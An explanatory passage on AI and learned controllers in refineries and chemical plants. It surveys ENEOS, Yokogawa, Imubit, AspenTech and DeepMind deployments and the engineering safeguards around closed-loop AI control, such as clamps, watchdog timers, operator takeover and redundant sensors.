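The companies ran repeated tests in the 13 months between the announcement of the two-day run and the start of continuous operation in January 2023. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation of AI-Based Autonomous Petrochemical Plant System* (2023) reports that the system uses 363 sensors for its predictions, controls 13 key factors and adjusts nine valves at the same time.

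The system thus moved three fewer valves than in 2021 and monitored about half as many factors. The companies give no reason. They may have counted differently, or returned three valves to ordinary PID loops after finding that AI control of them brought no benefit. A smaller system is easier to check and take over from, so the reduction may well have been an improvement.

The companies say the AI achieved "higher economy and efficiency than manual operations" but give no figure, so readers can't judge the size of the saving. They also say the AI steadied the whole unit when the flow of material changed, and a second chart shows a product property staying close to its target despite disturbances. ENEOS (2023) published almost the same text under its own name, so the two announcements are effectively one source, written by the developer and the user together.

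### The crude distillation unit

The second unit at Kawasaki, an atmospheric distillation unit, is more important to a refinery. Crude oil enters the refinery here, and a furnace heats it to about 350°C. A tall column at roughly atmospheric pressure then splits it into naphtha, kerosene, diesel and a heavy residue. Nearly everything downstream depends on these streams, so an unplanned stop can halt much of the site.

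Refineries change the crude they feed to this unit every few days. A lighter crude contains more naphtha and less residue, so the temperatures in the column shift, and operators must adjust the furnace, the reflux and how fast they draw off each product. If they react late, heavier molecules end up in the kerosene. Yokogawa has named large changes in raw material as a weakness of APC, and a model trained on many past crude changes could handle them better.

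Indian Chemical News' *Eneos and PFN commences world's first AI-based autonomous operation* (2024) reports that the AI began continuous operation on this unit in January 2024. It monitors 24 key factors and adjusts 13 valves to keep the unit steady when the crude or throughput changes. The unit has as many as 930 sensors. If each developed a fault once in ten years, one would fail about every four days, so a model that reads them all has to handle bad readings routinely, whereas a PID loop usually depends on one transmitter. Having many sensors also helps, because a model can often estimate a missing temperature from nearby readings. The companies haven't described how their model treats a faulty sensor.

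Globe-ing, a consulting firm, claims that this is the world's first continuous AI operation of such a unit. As with the butadiene unit, the reported result is greater stability and efficiency than manual operation, with no figures given.

At Yokkaichi, manual operation was a fair baseline because PID control and APC had both failed on the two valves. It is a poor baseline for the Kawasaki crude unit, because crude units are among the places where refineries most often use MPC. If the Kawasaki unit already had MPC, the useful comparison would be between that and the AI. If it didn't, ENEOS could have gained some of the same benefit by installing it. The announcements also don't make clear whether the AI sets valve openings directly or changes the setpoints of PID loops that move the valves. In the second case, its authority would be close to that of APC.

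ENEOS and Preferred Networks planned to extend the system to other ENEOS refineries and later sell it to other companies. ENEOS's undated page *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists only the two Kawasaki units as in regular operation.

### Acid gas removal at Fadhili

Natural gas often comes out of the ground with hydrogen sulfide, which is highly toxic, and carbon dioxide. Both form acids in water that corrode pipes, so a gas plant removes them before it sells the gas. In the usual process, the gas rises through a tall column, the absorber, while a solution of amine in water runs down and binds the two gases. The used amine goes to a second column, the regenerator, where heat from steam drives off the acid gases. Pumps return the clean amine to the absorber.

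Operators balance safety against cost. Too little amine, or amine that still carries acid gas, lets hydrogen sulfide into the product, while too much amine wastes steam and pumping power. Operators tend to circulate more amine than they need because contaminated gas is worse than a high steam bill. Hot weather makes the balance harder because warm amine binds less acid gas.

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated FKDPP agents control this process at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant. Each agent is a learned controller with its own policy. Yokogawa doesn't explain why it used several, but the structure of the process suggests likely reasons. A separate agent for each section has fewer valve combinations to learn. Engineers can commission one agent while the rest of the unit runs as before, and operators might be able to switch one off without losing the others.

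Separate agents can also work against each other. In an invented example, an absorber must remove 100 kmol of acid gas an hour. Clean amine enters with 0.05 mol of acid gas per mol of amine and can leave with 0.45, so each mol picks up 0.40 and the unit must circulate 250 kmol of amine an hour. The regenerator agent then cuts the steam per mol of amine by 10%, and the amine comes back carrying 0.10. Each mol can now pick up only 0.35, so the absorber agent has to circulate 286 kmol an hour, or 14% more. Total steam use rises by about 3%, even though the regenerator agent has met its own target. To avoid this, the agents need a shared reward, information about each other's moves or a fixed order of priority. Yokogawa hasn't published which of these it uses.

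The company introduced the system in three phases, each optimizing more sections, until the agents controlled the core of the unit. It trained the agents on a simulator of the plant, evaluated their reliability and then connected them to the plant's CENTUM VP control system to use the existing safety functions. Engineer Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* instead describes the phases as a simulator stage, a stepwise rollout by subsection and integration with the control system, and adds that the plant's interlocks remained fully intact. Both accounts describe a method similar to the one at Yokkaichi, but neither mentions a period in which operators entered the agents' values by hand. That step exposed the faults in the first controller at Yokkaichi, so it would be important to know whether Fadhili skipped it.

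Engineer Live also writes that the agents can adapt to scenarios outside their training, a stronger claim than Yokogawa's own.

The agents at Fadhili probably move valves directly, but this isn't certain. Yokogawa says that they "directly and autonomously control" the process, which suggests it. But in this announcement the company defines autonomous control by the AI's ability to work out a control method and cope with new situations, without mentioning which variable the AI writes. For its 2022 claim to a world first, Yokogawa counted only AI that directly changes manipulated variables.

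### What the first figures from Fadhili mean

Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in power, with steadier operation and far fewer manual interventions despite changes in ambient conditions. The detailed evaluation was still under way when it published these figures, but the company's president said the results had "already exceeded expectations". The Aramco executive in the same announcement spoke of efficiency and value in general terms and gave no figures.

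The three savings probably have the same cause. If "amine usage" means the amount in circulation, then using less amine also reduces the steam needed to clean it and the power needed to pump it. If it means the amine bought to replace losses, the link with steam is weaker. Yokogawa doesn't specify which it means or what the savings are measured against. A plant that takes in 10% less gas needs roughly 10% less amine even without better control, so a fair comparison would measure use per unit of acid gas removed, over periods with similar weather. Using less amine also reduces the safety margin. Yokogawa has not published how close the product gas came to its hydrogen sulfide limit before and after, which an engineer would want to know to judge the trade-off.

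No final evaluation seems to have appeared in 2026. In November, Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) still called the same figures first measurements that awaited detailed evaluation. Le Fil IA is a French news site where software writes and publishes articles without a human reading them first, so this is only weak evidence that no newer results exist.

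Aramco's own description of its AI leaves unclear how much authority the AI has at the plant. According to MEED's *Industrial AI drives a new era of value realisation* (2026), the company's agents act autonomously within guardrails, one of which is that a human remains "in the loop". This phrase usually means that a person approves each action, which is incompatible with closed-loop control of valves. Aramco may mean only that operators watch and can step in, which Chai (2026) calls human "on the loop" in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a set of Yokogawa slides.

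### From custom projects to a standard function

Yokkaichi and Fadhili were custom projects. In November 2026 Yokogawa began selling a version of its control system with AI functions as standard, which it announced in *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026). The title names two functions, AI control and AI estimation. According to Le Fil IA, AI control runs an FKDPP model as a block inside the field control station, the computer that also executes the PID loops, and operators follow it on their usual screens like a PID loop. Donepudi and colleagues describe a different arrangement, in which the AI runs on a separate station that exchanges data with the control system over a network.

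A standard block makes it easier to let a learned controller move a valve, but it may also make the decision look more routine than it is. Even if the block is the same at every site, each site still needs its own model, simulator and checks. Le Fil IA reports that the plant's owner evaluates the model before using it. JSR had Yokogawa's engineers working alongside its own for well over a year, but a customer who buys the function with a new software release may have much less help.

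Other suppliers have limited AI to advising operators. Emerson (2026) introduced five AI agents that monitor equipment in power and water plants and recommend actions, while operators "always retain command".

### Whether the software's authority has grown

The table lists the valve-moving systems whose companies have stated at least which unit the AI controls, in the order in which they began.

| Unit and start | Method | Measurements | Valves moved | Time in operation | Baseline and result |
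|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki, 2021 | Forecasting model | 25 factors | 12 | 2 days | No baseline; one product property stayed within limits |
| Butadiene column, Yokkaichi, January 2022 | FKDPP | Not published | 2 | 35 days, then a trial of almost a year; adopted in March 2023 | Manual control; 40% less of the steam used to hold the level |
| Butadiene extraction, Kawasaki, January 2023 | Forecasting model | 363 sensors, 13 factors | 9 | Continuous | Manual control; "higher economy and efficiency", no figures |
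| Crude distillation, Kawasaki, January 2024 | Forecasting model | 930 sensors, 24 factors | 13 | Continuous | Manual control; more stable and efficient, no figures |
| Acid gas removal, Fadhili, announced October 2025 | Several FKDPP agents | Not published | Not published | Not published | Baseline not stated; 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power, all preliminary |

Every result in the last column comes from the companies that supply or use the system.

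The number of valves AI controls per unit has hardly grown. ENEOS started with 12 in 2021, went down to nine on the same unit and reached 13 on a much larger one. An MPC on a crude unit can adjust several dozen setpoints, so 13 valves is modest by the standards of existing software. The AI at Fadhili may control more, since its agents cover the core of a whole unit, but Yokogawa hasn't given a number.

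The Yokkaichi project deliberately limited the AI to two valves, because it took on only what PID and APC had failed to automate. Kobuchi's slides and Chai's show that both valves regulate waste heat, and that steam makes up any shortfall. Other sections of the same column are under PID and APC control, and the AI has to take them into account, according to Kobuchi (小渕, 2025) in *YOKOGAWAのAI技術と省エネルギー*. The crude unit at Kawasaki is a more ambitious case, because established methods usually work there.

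Kawasaki is the only site in the table where AI runs more than one unit. Neither ENEOS nor Preferred Networks has described any coordination between the two AI systems there, so they may work independently. If so, people and the older control layers would still have to handle any disturbance that passes from one unit to another.

Time in operation has grown most clearly, from two days to several years. Chai counts three years of full operation at Yokkaichi, and both Kawasaki systems had run for more than two years by the autumn of 2026 if they stayed in service. But a system can be in continuous operation even if operators take over a valve every night, and none of the companies has published how often that happens. Yokogawa claims a large decrease in manual interventions at Fadhili, which implies that some remain. The longest period without anyone touching the valves that a company has reported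 for these systems is still 35 days, at Yokkaichi in 2022.

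## Systems that set targets or only advise

Most AI in process plants does not control valves directly. It writes setpoints for existing control loops or makes recommendations that operators can accept or reject. Direct control often gains little, because a learned controller has little to improve where a PID loop already holds a temperature well. Yoshiro Sakura, a production technology manager at ENEOS Materials, said in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* that when the company chose a column in Yokkaichi for reinforcement learning, it "did not want to replace PID or APC where they already work well". Operators had been adjusting that column's two valves about every 15 minutes.

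Starting with setpoints is also safer, because the PID loops keep running if the software stops. Much of the financial gain comes from choosing better setpoints. A refinery can keep a reactor within a degree of its setpoint all week and still lose money because the setpoint is five degrees too low.

### What a setpoint steers

A fluid catalytic cracker turns heavy oil into gasoline, diesel and lighter gases. The oil meets hot catalyst powder at the bottom of a vertical pipe, the riser, and its large molecules break apart as the mixture travels upward. Carbon collects on the catalyst, and a second vessel, the regenerator, burns it off. A hotter riser cracks more of the oil, which yields more gasoline up to a point, then too much gas. It also puts more load on the gas compressor, the regenerator and the columns downstream, so one temperature setpoint affects the whole unit.

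*FCC unit yield improvement with artificial intelligence* (Hwang and Mukund, 2022) describes how one refinery chose such targets before it used AI. Once a week, planners ran a linear program, an economic model that searches for the most profitable mix of feeds and products. The solution was usually to feed more oil rather than crack it harder. Operations staff then slowly raised the upper limit on feed in the APC, and the APC pushed the feed up to that limit. As the equipment fouled, process engineers and operators adjusted the bounds on the riser temperature by hand. The planning model included product values but little detail on equipment limits, and the APC enforced those limits without accounting for yields. Hwang and Mukund work for Imubit, a Houston company that sells software to fill this gap.

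Software that sets targets recalculates them every few minutes and sends them to the APC or directly to the DCS. It does not change the PID loops, their modes or output limits, the interlocks, or the SIS.

However, the targets can now move much further in a day. Suppose engineers allow a riser temperature between 520 and 535°C and moves of at most 0.5°C every ten minutes. These invented limits look cautious, but the software could still cross the whole range in five hours, which is less than the time between lab samples at a refinery that tests its product three or four times a day. Separate ranges also don't rule out bad combinations. The highest permitted temperature and the highest permitted feed rate might each be harmless alone but overload the compressor together.

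### Neural-network optimizers in closed loop

Engineers were already using neural networks inside MPC at refineries, paper mills and food plants in the 1990s. Suppliers now add RL on top of a model learned from plant records. Buenemann (2025), in *The Secret Ingredient to Process Optimization*, reports that ARC Advisory Group named the category "Closed Loop AI Optimization" in 2024 and defined it as machine learning that directly controls plant operations. ARC uses "directly" more loosely than Yokogawa does, since the software usually writes setpoints.

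Imubit, where Buenemann works, claims the largest number of installations, with more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide (*Customers and results*). The fullest account of any of them covers Big West Oil's 36,000-barrel-a-day refinery in Utah. An engineer from the refinery and one from Imubit wrote it for the refining quarterly PTQ (2025).

An undersized debutanizer, a column that separates light gases from gasoline, had held back Big West's cracker. The column kept flooding, meaning that rising vapor held the liquid up on the trays and ruined the separation. Big West first had to change how it stored data, because its archive compressed the readings too heavily for a model to learn from them. Engineers then built inferentials, which are models that continuously estimate a lab-measured quality from other readings. Next, they trained a neural network on years of records to imitate the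 column, and an RL controller practiced on that imitation through hundreds of thousands of runs. The two engineers recommend using many years of records so that the model sees enough setpoint changes.

The finished controller sets two targets, the heat supplied to the reboiler and the temperature of the returning reflux. PTQ reports 2% more throughput. A similar controller sets two temperatures on a column that strips light material from diesel. Removing this material raises the flash point, the temperature at which the fuel's vapor can ignite. Big West had kept the flash point 5 to 10°F above the specification as a precaution, which sacrificed some diesel, and cut this excess by about 4 to 5°F. Buenemann describes an unnamed single-site refinery with the same flooding problem, where the margin shrank from 5 to 3°F and diesel recovery rose by 0.4%. If that refinery is Big West, the two accounts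 give conflicting figures for the reduction, unless one measures the planned margin and the other the actual excess.

In *Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, Buenemann describes a third controller at an unnamed refinery that also resembles Big West. It adjusted the riser temperature, which operators had previously changed about once a week. Yields improved, but the gain slowed after changes at the crude tower altered the feed, and the engineers had to retrain the model. Until then, the software was presumably setting targets based on the old feed. Buenemann doesn't explain how long this lasted or how anyone noticed.

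Imubit's financial figures are harder to use. Imubit's *Hydrocracker Yield Improvement* describes an unnamed unit that processes 115,000 barrels a day. The software sets the average bed temperatures of two reactor stages as targets for the existing APC. The paper puts the gain at $8 million to $12 million a year, or $22,000 to $33,000 a day. It also gives a figure of almost $1.50 a barrel, which would be about $170,000 a day if it applied to all the feed, so it must apply to something narrower. Imubit's customer page gives $2 million to $4 million a year per hydrocracker. The $8 million to $12 million figure comes from two months of operation scaled up to a year "at 80% engagement". The 80% might be the measured share of time the software was in service, or only an assumption for the scaling.

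Another of Imubit's systems runs a rotary kiln that processes petroleum coke, a solid refinery by-product. The site had no APC, so the software sends setpoints for air, natural gas and rotation speed directly to the basic control loops. Buenemann reports 15 to 20% less gas per ton of coke. The customer page names a kiln operator, Oxbow, and gives 15 to 30%.

According to Imubit's *Operate and monitor AI in production*, operators can switch the controller off, change the size of its moves, and change its constraints within ranges that engineers set. None of the accounts above gives these ranges, so people outside the plants cannot judge how much authority the software has.

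### Optimizers across several units

Emerson's AspenTech sells GDOT, a different kind of optimizer that coordinates several units through their APC and has a long record in closed loop. *Modelling for ULSD optimisation* (Dahlgren, Rigden and Terndrup, 2011) describes its use at Chevron's Pembroke refinery, in Wales, on the units that make kerosene, diesel and gas oil. At Pembroke, GDOT was essentially a refinery linear program running online, with about 18 variables available for controlling production and quality. Schedulers stopped fixing the flow of each diesel component and instead gave the system product specifications and the range of choices it could optimize over.

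The system had been in service since late 2006 "with essentially 100% utilisation", even when the crude changed substantially, and middle distillate production rose by as much as 10%. Two of the three authors worked for the supplier and the other for Chevron. Even so, utilization over more than four years is better evidence of whether operators tolerated the software than a gain over two months. The evidence would be stronger if the authors had also reported how often operators narrowed the limits, since an optimizer can be switched on all day while tight limits prevent it from changing anything.

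Confair and Berrios-Soto, a former control engineer at LyondellBasell's Houston refinery and a marketing manager at AspenTech, give a newer account. Each unit's advanced process control (APC) used to pursue its own specifications, and operators corrected the result by adjusting APC limits. An optimizer above the APC then coordinated the units and predicted the quality of the finished tanks, so it could correct a diesel tank before it was full. They report that diesel output rose by 2%. AspenTech's *Motiva Sees Tangible Operational Gains, Strengthens Overall Profitability with Aspen GDOT* claims 1% more jet fuel at Motiva, another refining company.

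AspenTech also sells a nonlinear APC product based on deep learning. According to AspenTech, Phillips 66 has used it to raise throughput and recovery of natural gas liquids.

Software can update setpoints automatically without machine learning. Yokogawa's *Dynamic real time optimizer for hydrocracker unit in refinery* describes software at Aramco's Riyadh refinery that reads live data, runs a physical simulation of the unit and sends new targets to the APC without human approval. Yokogawa completed the project in 2023 and writes that it "anticipates" higher efficiency, but it reports no measured gain. Engineers can inspect the simulation's equations, but the software has the same kind of control authority as Imubit's.

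| Unit | Method | Setpoints written | Share of time in service | Result reported by supplier or user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debutanizer, Big West | RL on a neural-network model | 2 | Not published | 2% more throughput |
| Diesel stripper, Big West | RL on a neural-network model | 2 | Not published | 4–5°F less excess flash point |
| Hydrocracker, unnamed | Neural network | 2 | "80% engagement", perhaps assumed | $8–12 million a year, scaled up from two months |
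| Coke kiln, unnamed | RL on a neural-network model | 3 | Not published | 15–20% less gas per ton |
| Distillate units, Pembroke | Online linear program (GDOT) | About 18 variables available | "Essentially 100%" from late 2006 | Up to 10% more middle distillate |
| Distillate units, Houston | Nonlinear and APC models combined | Not published | Not published | 2% more diesel |

### Google's cooling systems

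A well-known move from advice to direct control took place in Google's data centers, not in a process plant. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built software that recommended settings for the fans, ventilation and other cooling equipment. DeepMind reported that the software cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. Managers decided whether to follow each recommendation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018). Other neural networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the recommended settings would not push a data center past its limits.

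In August 2018, Gamble and Gao announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the software now controlled the cooling directly, under operators' supervision. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported that the old arrangement had required too much effort from operators. Every five minutes, the new system collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. ITWeb reported that the system chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use that met a set of safety constraints, then sent it to the data center, where the local control system checked it again. At one decision every five minutes, operators would have had to approve 288 a day.

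ITPro's *Google hands over data centre cooling controls to AI* reports that a person could take over at any time. MacSurfer's *Google just put an AI in charge of keeping its data centers cool* reports that direct control saved 12% at first and about 30% after nine months, as the software gathered more data. These figures can't show whether removing the person helped or hurt, because the advisory system's 40% was a maximum and the 30% came from a controller that was still improving.

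DeepMind and Google then tried the approach in buildings they did not own. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports live experiments at two facilities with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building controls, which saved about 9% of energy at one and 13% at the other. The researchers had trouble evaluating the controller, learning from past records and keeping within constraints, and these problems apply equally to a chemical plant. A mistake can be more dangerous in a chemical plant than in a data center, where overheating endangers the servers, because equipment such as a hydrocracker contains hot hydrogen at high pressure.

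### Recommendations a person must enter

Chemical Processing reported in November 2026 that Evonik Oxeno, the part of Evonik that makes C4 chemicals, had advisory models in live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. A full physical simulation of these processes takes too long to help an operator whose feed has just changed, so Evonik ran more than a million simulations in advance and trained the models on the results. The models combine machine learning with equations for thermodynamics and reaction rates, and they recommend operating conditions within seconds.

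Evonik's researchers put the models' recommendations on an operator dashboard in late 2024 for a distillation process that recovers 1-butene. Operators reviewed each recommendation before changing anything. Average daily steam use was 6% lower afterward, and the product stayed within its specifications. This is a before-and-after comparison, so the feed, the throughput or operators' attention to steam may also have changed. Evonik could separate these effects by hiding the dashboard in randomly chosen weeks. The company is developing automatic transfer of the models' results to the control system, which would close the loop.

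Evonik is being more cautious with Imubit's software in Singapore. The pilot, which Imubit (2026) announced in April, gives engineers and operators information about how long a catalyst will last and lets them test scenarios. The companies also plan to set baselines and ways to measure results, and Evonik will decide on any further step only after reviewing the results. Imubit describes advisory mode as the usual first stage, in which experienced operators compare recommended setpoints with their own judgment and identify unusual cases that the model needs to learn.

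At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell's assistant warns operators about trouble but sets no targets. It monitors a delayed coker, where heavy oil solidifies into coke in large drums that the refinery fills and empties in turn. BIC Magazine reports that the system correctly forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm, which could be enough time to prevent an unplanned release to the flare. The numbers of false warnings and missed events are not public. Operators would soon stop reading the warnings if many were false, and they could not rely on the absence of a warning if the system missed many events.

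Honeywell's other large project of this kind, announced in October 2026, is still a plan. The platform will help engineers at the Dangote refinery in Nigeria find bottlenecks, investigate faults and assess possible adjustments. Chemical Processing reports that Honeywell's preliminary estimate is more than $60 million a year in gross benefits at full capacity. That would be about 25 cents a barrel at the refinery's present 650,000 barrels a day. The estimate depends on people acting on what the platform shows them.

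### Agents built on language models

Suppliers announced several "agents" in the autumn of 2026. An agent here is software that carries out a series of steps toward a goal, often with a large language model choosing the steps. In December, Emerson (2026) added agents for two AspenTech programs to its AVA platform. Engineers using HYSYS, a process simulator, can ask its agent why a simulation fails to converge or which method to use for a fluid's properties. The agent for Unified PIMS, which is refinery planning software, can draw up plans, assess disruptions and help with crude purchases. A user directs the work, and Emerson mentions no connection to the plant's controls.

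The planning agent could still affect a plant. Refineries derive their weekly targets from planning models of this sort, so a wrong price or missing constraint can affect a setpoint after several people have passed the plan along. The agent's influence depends on how closely the planner checks the plan and whether a downstream optimizer automatically takes its specifications from the plan.

Schneider Electric, the chip company NVIDIA and Hewlett Packard Enterprise announced plans in October for agents that run on computers at the plant. Chemical Processing lists their purposes as monitoring control systems, cybersecurity and energy optimization. The first two can be done without sending commands to the process. Energy optimization could mean anything from producing a report to changing a setpoint, and because the companies have only announced plans, there is no operating record to show which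 the agents would do.

Most experiments in which a language model controls equipment have been run in simulation. In *Pre-Trained Large Language Models for Industrial Control* (2023), Song and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated building's heating and cooling system, a few examples and the current readings, then applied the action it chose. It performed about as well as reinforcement learning methods while needing few examples. Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, but some of the experiment's limits would remain with a better model. A building warms and cools slowly, and average performance in a simulator reveals little about rare errors. Refinery operators would also need to know how long the model takes to reply and whether it gives the same answer twice to the same readings.

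### When advice works like a closed loop

An AI system that a plant calls advisory can still work much like a closed loop if operators enter nearly every value it proposes. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether they are checking those values. Suppose a system makes 10,000 recommendations, 100 of which would harm the process, and operators accept 98% and reject 200. If the rejections include 95 of the harmful recommendations, only five get through, and the operators are an excellent safeguard. If operators reject at random, they catch about two, and 98 get through. A closed loop would pass all 100 except those its limits blocked, so operators who reject at random add almost no protection.

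To tell these cases apart, a plant would have to log every recommendation with the state of the process, the operator's response and the response time. Engineers could later run the recommendations through a simulator and mark the harmful ones without knowing which the operators had accepted. The rejection rates for harmful and harmless recommendations would then show how well the operators' review works. Harmful recommendations should be rare, so collecting enough of them might take years, but a plant can insert deliberately wrong ones during training. Big West already runs copies of its controllers offline so that operators can practice handling upsets, and the same setup would work for these tests.

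Response times would be informative even if nobody judged whether the operators' decisions were right. An operator who approves new values for three setpoints within two seconds, shift after shift, is not checking them against anything. The number of requests also matters. A system that makes one proposal every ten minutes makes 72 in a 12-hour shift, and five such systems would make 360, on top of the hundreds of interventions operators already make.

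During an upset, even operators who normally accept all recommendations are too busy with alarms to enter them, so the advice stops reaching the plant. A closed-loop optimizer, by contrast, keeps writing setpoints until a limit stops it or someone switches it off.

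## Engineering limits around an AI controller

Most of the limits that can stop a closed-loop AI are in the control system that receives its commands. Companies that let AI move valves have published few of their settings, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

An AI controls the liquid level at the bottom of a distillation column by moving a steam valve, much as the Yokkaichi system does with its two valves. More steam boils off more liquid and lowers the level. The AI runs on its own computer, reads measurements from the DCS once a minute and sends back a requested valve opening. The valve is 40% open, and the AI requests 70%. Engineers have configured the DCS to accept only values from 30 to 60% and to move the valve by at most two percentage points a minute.

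### From the measurements to the valve

The first barrier checks the measurements before the AI uses them. Many transmitters send a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 marking the bottom of the measuring range and 20 the top. A current clearly outside those values usually means a fault. Software can also reject a reading that jumps faster than the process could change, or one that hasn't changed for several minutes.

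Engineers must then decide what happens after a bad reading. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* (2024) describes a refinery's fired heater that nearly burned during a startup. The temperature reading went off the top of its scale, and the DCS switched the loop to manual, as it does by default when a signal looks faulty. The loop held its last output, which supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising, and no one noticed the change of mode during the busy startup. Holding the last output is sensible when a thermocouple has failed but dangerous when the heater is too hot. Engineers need to make this decision for each of an AI controller's inputs. The AI could keep running for a while without the outdoor temperature, but it should give up control of the steam valve if it loses the level reading.

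A second check compares the present conditions with those in the training data. Testing each reading separately against its highest and lowest training values misses unusual combinations. In a boiling liquid, for example, temperature and pressure normally rise together. A common measure of distance for two such readings is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρ·z₁·z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are how many standard deviations each reading lies from its average and ρ is the correlation between them. If ρ is 0.9 and both readings are one standard deviation high, d² is about 1, which is ordinary. If the temperature is one standard deviation high and the pressure one low, d² is 20. Each reading alone looks normal, but the pair almost never occurs in the training data, so either a transmitter is wrong or the column is doing something new. In both cases the AI should hand over control.

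If the threshold is too tight, the AI drops out whenever the weather changes, and if it is too loose, the check does nothing. Google's data-center software uses a related test, one of eight safeguards that Gamble and Gao list. The software estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards those with low confidence. The filter is useful, but the estimate comes from the same kind of model and data as the action, so a mistake in the data can lead the software to give a bad action high confidence.

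The DCS then applies clamps, which are fixed limits on what it will accept. The value clamp cuts the AI's request from 70% to 60%. The rate limit lets the valve open by 2 percentage points a minute, so it takes ten minutes to go from 40% to 60%. If the AI withdraws its request after four minutes, the valve has only reached 48%. The operators also have those ten minutes to notice the movement and ask why the AI requested so much steam.

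A clamp can delay the AI's control moves if the AI doesn't receive the valve's actual position. Suppose the AI calculates each request by adding a change to its previous one, and its request has reached 70% while the clamp holds the valve at 60%. If it then lowers the request by two points a minute, the valve won't start to close for five minutes. PID controllers have the same problem when their output reaches a limit, and engineers solve it by feeding the real output back into the calculation. Takami and colleagues gave their controller on the three-tank rig the valve's opening as an input, which serves the same purpose.

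A clamp can also block the right move. If the feed to the column drops by half, the column may need the steam valve only 20% open, but the lower clamp holds it at 30%. With a rate limit of two points a minute, closing the valve from 60% to 30% takes 15 minutes, which may be too slow if the column is overheating. Engineers could allow the valve to close faster than it opens, or make the band depend on the feed rate, but each refinement adds settings that someone has to check.

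### When the AI stops or someone stops it

If the AI stops running, the DCS may keep applying its last command. A watchdog timer prevents this. The AI's computer adds one to a counter every minute, and the DCS takes control away from the AI if the counter hasn't changed for, say, three minutes. *APM Control Functions & Algorithms* (2003), a manual for an industrial controller, already listed a watchdog timer and a check for bad values among the standard logic blocks.

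If the AI's computer crashes just after requesting 70%, the valve keeps opening for three minutes, reaches 46% and stops there when the watchdog acts. The rate limit therefore determines how far the valve can travel before the DCS detects the failure.

A simple counter shows only that some program is still running. It may keep counting while the model hangs and repeats its last answer, or while the model calculates new answers from hour-old measurements. In a better design, the DCS sends a changing number with the measurements, and the AI's software returns that number only with a freshly calculated command. The DCS can then detect stale data as well as a crash by checking for an old number.

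The loop's mode in the DCS determines which command reaches the valve. An AI usually needs its own mode alongside manual, automatic and cascade, and the DCS should allow that mode only while certain conditions hold, such as a healthy level transmitter, a working watchdog and a feed above some minimum. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *AI's use in chemical plant operations* (2022), Hiroaki Kanokogi, a Yokogawa manager who helped invent FKDPP, says that control room staff still have to monitor the AI, as they do PID control and APC. They can do so only if the screen clearly shows which controller is operating the valve. In the heater case, nobody noticed that the loop's mode had changed.

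When an AI controller stops controlling a valve, the controller that takes over should start from the valve's current position. For example, if a PID loop takes over with the valve at 58%, a gain of 2 and an error of 3 points, its proportional term contributes 6. The DCS should set the rest of the PID output to 52, so that the first output is 58%. If it instead reuses a value of 38 from the last time the loop ran, the first output is 44% and the valve jumps 14 points. The DCS may also set the loop's setpoint to the current level and let the operator move it back gradually. Plants already use this method, called bumpless transfer, when switching between manual and automatic control.

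Google's cooling system has the same features. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically and smoothly switches to a neutral state, and ordinary rules take over the cooling. Falling back on rules is easier in a data center that already had working ones. At Yokkaichi, no PID loop had ever managed the two valves, so the fallback was a person. The DCS could hold the valves where they are or move them slowly to openings that an operator approved earlier. Engineers have to choose between these options in advance for each valve.

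The AI can also perform badly without crashing. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners abroad, advises plants to set thresholds for returning to non-AI control. The length of time a command stays clamped is a convenient one. If the AI requests 70% for an hour while the clamp holds the valve at 60%, either the engineers didn't expect the current conditions or the AI is giving poor commands. An alarm after ten minutes would prompt the operators to find out which.

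Interlocks and the SIS come last and override everything before them. If an interlock closes the steam valve because the column has lost its cooling water, the AI's old request for 70% must not take effect when the interlock releases. The DCS should switch the loop to manual when the interlock acts, so that a person decides when the AI may start again.

### A level sensor that sticks

Suppose the level transmitter sticks at 50%, which is its normal reading and also the AI's target. The feed to the column then increases. The steam valve would have to be 50% open to keep the level steady, but it is at 45%, so the real level rises by half a point a minute. Because the reading still matches its target, the AI leaves the valve alone. If its reward penalizes steam use, it may even close the valve a little. The level reaches a dangerous 80% within an hour, or in half that time if the AI closes the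 valve to 40%.

The limits around an AI controller can fail to detect a level transmitter that keeps reading 50% while the actual level rises. Every command stays between 30 and 60%, and none changes by more than two points a minute. The transmitter's 12-milliamp signal is in the middle of its healthy range, and 50% is the most common reading in the training data. The watchdog counter keeps changing because the AI is working correctly. An interlock that uses the same transmitter doesn't act, and the operators' screen also shows 50%. The safety instrumented system (SIS) stops the process at 80% because it has its own level sensor. A PID loop with the same reading would also have let the level reach the trip.

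Three kinds of check could catch the fault earlier. A real level always moves a little, so software can raise an alarm if the reading changes by less than 0.1 point in ten minutes, although a partly blocked sensor may still produce enough noise to prevent the alarm. A second sensor that works on a different principle, such as radar instead of pressure, is unlikely to fail in the same way at the same time. Software can also compare what enters the column with what leaves it. If 40 tonnes an hour enter and 38 leave, two tonnes an hour are collecting somewhere, and a constant level reading must be wrong. Flowmeters with an error of 1% each would add an uncertainty of only about half a tonne an hour, well below the two-tonne difference. The method would miss a leak into the column that bypasses the meters, or a much slower rise.

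CISA recommends training staff to check an AI's output against other sources, including vibration and temperature sensors and their own senses. At a column, for example, someone could go and look at the gauge glass, a window on the vessel that shows the liquid directly.

### Building limits into the learned controller

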